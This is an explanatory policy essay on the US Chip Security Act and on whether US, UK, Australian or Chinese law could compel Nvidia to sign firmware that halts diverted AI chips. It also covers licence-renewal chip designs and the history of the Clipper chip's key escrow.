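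Under that text, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on any advanced data-centre AI chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce names.

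The mechanism could be something outside the chip, such as periodic audits at the customer's site, regular statements from a US company that it still controls all its chips, or timed location checks through a trusted server. Commerce can also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

| Deadline | What Commerce must or may do | Date if the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
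|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Must publish proposed rules | 27 September 2027 |
| 1 year | Must issue the final rule and require the mechanisms | 31 December 2027 |
| 2 years | Must assess whether to strengthen them, then reassess annually for three years | 31 December 2028 |
| 2 years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms it identified | 31 December 2030, after the first assessment |

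The bill's first version required the mechanisms sooner, within 180 days, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise. The text has also softened since the committee approved it. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, but under the June version the rule only "may include" one. Rehman also objects that an operator who knows when a periodic audit is coming can move incriminating hardware beforehand.

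The June text of the bill neither requires nor bans remote disabling. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing limits a chip to certain places). A vendor could still add remote disabling voluntarily, and another clause preserves the government's other enforcement powers, including those under export law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process", but the June text has no such prohibition.

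Commerce would still need a legal basis for requiring an off switch. The first-year rule is about verification, which an off switch doesn't provide. The later assessments offer a stronger basis, because Commerce must study ways to prevent unauthorised use and may then require "additional mechanisms". Nvidia could reply, probably correctly, that Congress plainly did not have a kill switch in mind. But the clause literally limits only what the bill directs Commerce to do, not what Commerce may choose to do.

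The Chip Security Act's chances improved in late 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate was set to add it to the defence bill with two other export-control measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though negotiators could still change its wording.

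### The industry's objection

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

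Foster has an interest in the answer, but other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has also made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that the basic function is infeasible.

The association's argument about reliability is stronger. A check that works for cooperative customers may not work against a smuggler with a laboratory, and false alarms across millions of chips could overwhelm investigators. Trade groups want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. The dispute matters less under the June text, because Commerce could satisfy the law with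 audits alone if the location checks worked poorly.

### Ordering Nvidia to halt 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a cloud company in Southeast Asia lawfully bought 10,000 H100s and then secretly moved them to a data centre in China. The chips fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers and cost about $300 million, at $30,000 per chip. US officials know where the chips are but can't retrieve them. They have the serial numbers and want Nvidia to sign firmware that halts those chips. Nvidia could write the 10,000 identifiers into the firmware file, much as the FBI wanted Apple to write in the identifier of a single iPhone.

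This would be compelled signing, and no US statute clearly provides for it.

| Legal power | For the 10,000 chips already in China | For chips not yet exported |
|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act | Doubtful | Not useful |
| Export-licence conditions | Only as a threat about future licences | Yes, Commerce could make an off switch a condition of export |
| Emergency economic powers | Arguable | Could ban exports without an off switch |
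| Defense Production Act | Weak | Weak |
| Chip Security Act | No | Verification first, and possibly more from about 2029 |

*The All Writs Act.* A court can use this Act only to support another order. In the San Bernardino case, that order was a warrant for a phone the FBI already had. An ordinary US search warrant would not cover servers in China. Prosecutors could instead file a forfeiture case, in which a court transfers property involved in a crime to the government. US law allows such cases against property abroad and lets judges issue orders to preserve the property while the case is pending. Prosecutors could argue that halting the GPUs preserves them from wear, though this would stretch the usual meaning of preserving a computer.

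The judge would then apply the test from the 1977 phone company case. Nvidia would be in a weaker position than Apple on one point, because the crime would be ongoing and the chips still in use. Writing the firmware would be a small burden for a company of its size. The larger burden would be lost sales, since all foreign customers would learn that a US court could turn off their chips. The Apple case never settled whether judges may count that kind of harm.

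Nvidia could also rely on the reasoning that won Apple its case in Brooklyn, where the judge refused to use the All Writs Act to grant a power that Congress had considered and withheld. If the Chip Security Act passes with its clause on kill switches, Nvidia could argue that Congress had considered this power too. The government would cite the clause preserving its other enforcement powers, but that clause protects the powers of the Commerce secretary and other department heads, and the All Writs Act gives its power to courts.

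*Export-licence conditions.* The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence and can suspend or revoke it. For new chips, these powers are the government's easiest way to get an off switch.

A condition written today does not bind chips exported last year, so Commerce would have to threaten to make future licences harder for Nvidia to get unless it signed the firmware. That could work, because since November Nvidia has needed licences for many sales in Southeast Asia as well as China, and companies have few ways to challenge export decisions in court. US export rules also forbid companies to service a chip they know was exported illegally. Nvidia would therefore need permission to send the halting firmware, which Commerce would presumably grant.

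*Emergency economic powers.* The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the main legal basis for US sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him "direct and compel" dealings with property in which a foreigner has an interest. It also covers people under US jurisdiction exercising any "power" over that property. The GPUs are foreign-owned, Nvidia is a US company, and its ability to sign firmware for them is arguably a power over them.

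There is some precedent for using the Act to require actions as well as prohibit them. During the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis in 1981, the president ordered US banks to transfer Iranian assets, and the Supreme Court upheld the transfers in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. But the banks only had to move money they already held, whereas Nvidia would have to create something, a distinction Apple relied on in 2016. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports, and a court might read "compel" just as narrowly. Still, the Act is the best of the five for chips already abroad, because its text at least covers foreign property and positive acts.

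The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make a company accept its orders and fill them before other business when national defence requires it. The government could try to order firmware that halts chips in the same way it orders equipment. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order for a service it does not perform, and Nvidia does not sell a service that disables its customers' chips. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on military use, but chose a different penalty. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

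The Chip Security Act would help officials find the 10,000 GPUs but would not make Nvidia halt them. Its requirements apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so even a stronger mechanism adopted in 2030 would not automatically apply to chips that had stayed in the same building since 2026.

The government might never need to use these laws. Huang has promised senators that Nvidia will work with the government against smuggling, and the company depends on officials for its export licences. As in Australia, an informal request may be enough to get cooperation that no tested legal power can compel.

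### Would a UK or Australian notice reach a chipmaker?

The Australian law probably covers Nvidia, because Nvidia sells complete AI computers as well as GPUs and updates the firmware of both. The company would probably be covered even if a GPU on its own isn't one of the "data processing devices" whose makers the law also lists.

Australia might still be unable to order the halt. The listed activities must have a connection with Australia, and these chips are in China. Halting a chip also doesn't fit easily into the list of acts a notice may require, which mostly concerns access to data and help with investigations. The ban on systemic weaknesses would be less of an obstacle than it was to a demand for the signing key, because it protects encryption and authentication, and firmware that halts 10,000 named GPUs weakens neither.

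The British definition fits a chipmaker less well. It covers anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK or controls a telecommunication system there, and selling a GPU involves neither. Nvidia might qualify through another business, such as GeForce Now, which streams games to British customers. The government would then have to argue that a notice to Nvidia as a streaming company could also cover the firmware of chips it had sold to others.

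Even if that argument succeeded, a UK notice could not be used to shut down a data centre, because notices exist to help carry out warrants for communications and other information. They are more suited to spying. If a suspect were using GPUs in a London data centre, the police might want Nvidia to sign firmware that copied data from those GPUs. But it would usually be simpler to serve the data centre's operator, which controls the servers and is easier to reach under the Act.

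### Could the operator just not install it?

Ordering a vendor to sign an update is of little use if nobody installs it. The operator in China controls its servers, can disconnect them from the internet and has a strong reason to avoid an update meant to disable them. Neither a signature check nor a block on installing older versions makes a GPU fetch a new one.

Nvidia could hide the command in a routine update, which the operator might download through an intermediary. But a careful operator tests each version on a few machines first. If the update stopped one server of eight GPUs, the operator would lose 0.08% of the chips and keep the update off the other 1,249 servers. Nvidia could instead set the halt for a later date, when most of the servers might have the update. Every honest customer would also receive the hidden command, and once that became public, many would put off installing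 Nvidia's security fixes.

An operator who refuses updates will eventually be unable to run new AI software, which needs newer drivers, but can keep using existing software for years. An order to halt these GPUs would therefore probably fail in practice even if a court upheld it.

### Proposals for chips that need a renewed licence

Some researchers and lawmakers want chips that stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. No US law requires such a chip. When Foster was preparing his bill in 2025, Reuters reported that he wanted rules to stop chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. That requirement did not become part of the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America reports that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require operators to have licences for advanced GPUs and prevent a chip from connecting until someone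 had verified its licence.

In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed a version that a vendor could add to existing chips with a firmware update. A licence in such a scheme is a short signed message that is tied to one chip and allows it a fixed amount of use. The firmware checks the signature, counts the chip's work and stops the chip when it has used up its allowance. Counting work is safer than relying on the date, because an operator could set a server's clock back. Each licence also needs a fresh number, so the operator can't load the same one twice.

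An H100 running continuously for 90 days at 1,979 trillion operations per second would perform about 15 billion trillion operations. If the chip were busy only half the time, a licence for that many operations would last 180 days. The operator could carry the licence to the chip on a memory stick, so the scheme would work in a data centre with no internet connection.

Nvidia already licenses some software in a similar way. Its vGPU product, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, slows down if a machine fails to obtain a licence. But this is meant to stop ordinary businesses from using the software without paying, and it has not had to resist a state-backed operator willing to take the hardware apart. Petrie acknowledged that a firmware-only version would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but thought they might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

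The key that signs the licences would be a new target. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences and end the control, but could not use it to halt anyone's chips. The rightful holder could halt any customer's chips by not renewing the licence, and they would stop once the current licence expired. A broken licence server or a lost key could also stop the chips of customers who had done nothing wrong, so operators would want long licences and spare ones in storage, though long licences would also give smugglers more time before their chips stopped.

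If all 10,000 diverted H100s had needed 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and had run continuously, half would have stopped within 45 days of the last renewal and the rest within 90 days. The operator could not have prevented this by refusing an update. The government could have forbidden the renewals with a withholding order, which export law already allows, without making Nvidia write or sign anything.

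## Foreign buyers and rival governments

If a government can force a vendor to use or hand over its key, the vendor may lose customers who have nothing to do with any investigation. American technology firms made this argument in the 1990s against the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the US government would hold. Nvidia made the same argument in 2025, when China's internet regulator accused the company of being able to track its AI chips and turn them off remotely.

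### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to replace the original encryption with Clipper, which the NSA had designed. The FBI's director, Sessions (1993), estimated in a briefing for the White House that buying 9,000 of the devices would cost about $9 million.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the Clipper scheme worked. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret unit key. For every call, the two phones agreed on a new session key. A chip would not decrypt anything until the other phone sent it a 128-bit field. This field contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with that chip's unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits) that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine.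 The sending chip encrypted the whole field with another key, which all Clipper chips shared.

Police tapping a call would decrypt the field, read the serial number and take it, with their legal authorisation, to the two agencies that held the unit keys. The Clinton administration (1994) chose NIST, the standards agency, and a division of the Treasury. Each agency held a number as long as the key, and the police had to combine the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. If one number began 1011 and the other 0110, the key began 1101. A corrupt official who had only one of the numbers would learn nothing about the key, because every key would still be possible.

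Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a way round the scheme in 1994 while testing a related device that the NSA had lent him. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key was correct. It relied on a checksum with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find a false field that passed by trying about that many random ones on their own chip. If the user sent that field, the call would still go through with the NSA's strong encryption, but the police would recover nothing useful from the field. The flaw let customers escape the control, which is also what a smuggler would want to do with an AI chip, but it did not help outsiders listen in.

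AT&T was the only company to sell a Clipper product. The phone device cost more than $1,000, and the government was its only major customer. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

These sales figures are weak evidence about foreign buyers, since Americans didn't want the device either. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed in the market even without the flaw and the distrust, because it required expensive hardware for a job that software could increasingly do almost for free.

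Key escrow, the wider policy of storing keys for the government, outlived Clipper by several years, and its failure offers better evidence about foreign markets. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 former officials, executives and campaigners and concluded that the policy failed mainly because industry warned of lost sales abroad. France supported the American plan, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

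This shows that officials believed the warning, but it may not have been accurate. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought the government might have made escrow acceptable by keeping the keys in the country where a product was sold, such as Turkey, under that country's courts. Buyers could also switch easily then, whereas Nvidia's customers have far fewer alternatives. In 1993, a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

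### China and the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over supporting documents. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator said US experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips as mature. The regulator also cited US lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, which had led to the Chip Security Act. heise's *Nvidia's response to China* notes that the regulator did not name the experts.

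Nvidia denied the accusation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

The regulator published no technical findings, so there is no good reason to doubt this denial. But the denial covers only the chips as sold. Nvidia also holds the key that signs their firmware, and it cannot promise that no future law or court order will make it sign something harmful. A careful Chinese buyer would want to know whether its data centre could keep working if it refused an update, which depends as much on the data centre itself as on Nvidia's honesty.

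### What Beijing lets its companies buy

The Chinese restrictions soon went beyond the H20. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips.

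The US then relaxed its own rules for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. China let in only a few of the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that officials would let companies buy a limited number for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most of each company's US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

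Two anonymous sources said that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She put sales of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter at $2.4 billion, enough for only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. The Hong Kong figure may therefore be too high, or some of the chips may date from earlier quarters.

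Chinese companies can't legally import Nvidia's newest chips because Washington still bans them, but US limits don't explain the shortage of H200s. If each of the ten approved companies had an allowance of 100,000, the US would have permitted a million chips, at least five times Beijing's reported ceiling. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) does say that US conditions complicated the approvals. One condition requires the chips to pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan, which might also make a suspicious buyer worry about tampering.

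Fear of a remote shutdown would explain the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres, but it is harder to reconcile with some Chinese purchases. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports a purchase in October, and Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a similar case. These buyers may have ignored official advice. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product, at a list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia supplies the firmware for those too, so a government worried mainly about the vendor's control would have as much reason to stop that order, which it may still do. Keeping H200s outside the mainland also makes them easier for the US to reach.

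Industrial policy explains the record better. Nvidia's chips are strongest in training, where Chinese companies most need them. By favouring Chinese chips for inference, officials give domestic makers a large market where they can already compete.

Beijing also has a security reason to want independence that is unrelated to hidden switches. Huawei lost Google's apps and its supply of advanced chips through ordinary export rules, and the same could happen to any company that relies on Nvidia. The fear of being cut off and the wish to build up Chinese chipmakers support the same policy, so they are hard to separate. Together they explain more of China's actions than the accusation against the H20 does.

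Chinese AI companies seem to want more Nvidia chips. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that the companies were hurrying to rent computing power abroad before Washington restricted it.

### Would location checks help or hurt sales?

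Supporters of chip security mechanisms expect them to increase exports. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, said that better security would let the US keep expanding access to its technology. Officials who can't see where chips end up have to restrict whole countries. The export rule of November 2026 covers Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries because of an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (quoted in *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). An honest Brazilian company therefore has to wait because others smuggle chips, but officials might let it buy more if it could prove where its chips were.

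Nvidia predicts the opposite for built-in controls. Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" that would "irreparably harm" US economic and security interests. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres, so a hacker who took over such a switch could do damage well beyond the chips that worried Congress. Reber cites Clipper as proof that backdoors undermine customers' confidence.

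Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a related argument against export limits, saying they encourage Chinese rivals and that continued sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. The prospect of that reliance may persuade Washington, but it is also Beijing's best reason to limit the purchases.

Both forecasts could be right, because Nvidia's statement is mainly about remote disabling, whereas the bill's supporters are mainly talking about location checks. Nvidia now requires location software for some foreign customers, although its 2025 statement praised software that is optional and under the user's control. One forecast is also about how many chips officials approve, and the other is about how many customers order. If officials would approve 100,000 chips a year for a country without checks and 150,000 with them, Nvidia would sell more with the checks unless distrust pushed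 the country's demand below 100,000.

The actions of allied and partner countries so far give the supporters some encouragement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted such conditions to get the chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, in addition to US controls.

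European governments have worried more openly about American control, but they still buy American hardware. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in September 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The following month the European Commission invited bids for cloud services worth up to €180 million and said it would score bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law.

Fighter jets are a closer comparison. In March 2025 European politicians asked whether the US could disable the F-35s it had sold to allies, and the American office that runs the programme denied that the jet had a kill switch. A Danish member of parliament who had helped to choose the F-35 said he regretted it, but in October Denmark decided to buy 16 more. Buyers who distrust a product may keep buying it for many years if they have no good alternative and have already trained their staff on it.

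*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Some Asian data-centre companies expect to lose money because they lose Chinese customers under this rule, so their complaints are not evidence that they fear American control of their own chips.

The licensing records would be the best test of the supporters' forecast. If Commerce approves more chips, or approves them faster, for buyers with location checks than for similar buyers without them, the forecast is holding up. If it does neither, the forecast has failed, even if no customer objects to the checks.

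Nvidia's forecast would gain support if buyers in friendly countries began to write bans on remote controls into their contracts, or paid more for slower chips without them. A hacker breaking into a location service would also support its warning about security. Sales to China can't show whether the forecast is right, because Beijing has other reasons to hold them down. It will also be hard to tell whether Nvidia's new location requirement caused any fall in orders, because the requirement came within weeks of the revenue rule and the new export rule.

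### What Chinese law can demand or forbid

Nvidia is an American company, and Chinese officials cannot simply take a signing key from its offices in California. But several Chinese laws give the government power over Nvidia's staff, customers and subsidiaries in China.

| Chinese law | What it provides | What it could mean for a foreign chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism Law (2015) | Telecoms and internet companies must help the authorities with decryption | More likely to affect cloud companies that use the chips |
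| Cybersecurity Law (in force since 2017) | Network operators must help police and security agencies, and suppliers of network products must keep providing security fixes for the agreed period | Stopping updates because of a US order could break the law |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Nobody in China may give data stored there to foreign law enforcement without approval | Location reports to US officials could be illegal |
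| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Nobody may carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and victims can sue | Obeying a US order could lead to a lawsuit |
| Commerce ministry's blocking rules (2021) | The ministry can order Chinese companies, including foreign firms' local subsidiaries, not to obey certain foreign laws | Applies mainly when a foreign law restricts trade with a third country |

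None of these mentions signing keys. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, forbids officials from forcing commercial encryption firms to disclose source code and other proprietary information about their cryptography. This arguably covers signing keys, but a vendor might have trouble enforcing the protection against a security agency in a Chinese court.

Beijing's simplest power over a foreign vendor is to stop companies in China from buying its products. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration announced, with few details, that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure not to buy them. A vendor that wants to keep selling in China therefore has a reason to cooperate even when no law clearly obliges it to. Nvidia has a similar reason to cooperate with US officials, because it depends on them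 for export licences.

### When two states command the same key

Suppose the US government forbids Nvidia to sign updates for 10,000 H200 chips in Shanghai that it sold under licence, and the Chinese government orders it to keep fixing their security flaws. Nvidia couldn't obey both orders, and would almost certainly obey the US one, because the people who sign its firmware are probably within reach of US courts and could go to prison for a wilful breach.

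American judges are unlikely to accept Chinese law as an excuse. In *Aérospatiale* (1987) the Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence to foreign courts did not stop an American court from ordering a French company to produce such evidence. An earlier ruling, *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), suggests that judges should be more lenient with a firm that has tried in good faith to resolve the conflict. The Chinese data centre could meanwhile sue Nvidia's local subsidiary, as Nayara sued Microsoft in India.

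The European Union has had a blocking law since 1996. It covers only listed American laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, so it would not protect a European customer that lost updates under US chip controls.

Nvidia's best legal option would be to ask one government for an exception. The US government allowed updates for existing Huawei phones for over a year, and could do the same for security fixes to chips it had licensed. If neither government granted an exception, Nvidia could leave the market, much as Apple withdrew encrypted backups in the UK. The chips it had already sold would still need updates.

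A firm can also divide its keys between countries before any conflict arises. Apple did this with decryption keys in 2018, when it moved Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a state-owned local partner and began storing the keys in China. This arrangement resembles Baker's suggestion for Turkey. It spares Apple some conflicts but leaves its Chinese customers less protected, because the Chinese authorities can now seek their data through Chinese courts.

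A chipmaker could similarly build a different public key into the root of trust of the chips it sells in each region. If a Chinese company held the matching signing key for chips sold in China, a US order to Nvidia would not affect those chips. But the Chinese government could then order that company to sign firmware that removed any American limits, so the US government would probably refuse to license the chips.

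Another design would require two signatures on every update, one from Nvidia and one from a Chinese company. The US government could not halt the chips without the Chinese company's signature, and the Chinese government could not remove American limits without Nvidia's. If both companies instead held copies of a single key, either government could order firmware signed without the other's consent. But requiring two signatures would also let either government block a security fix, so a trade dispute might leave thousands of chips running firmware with a known flaw.
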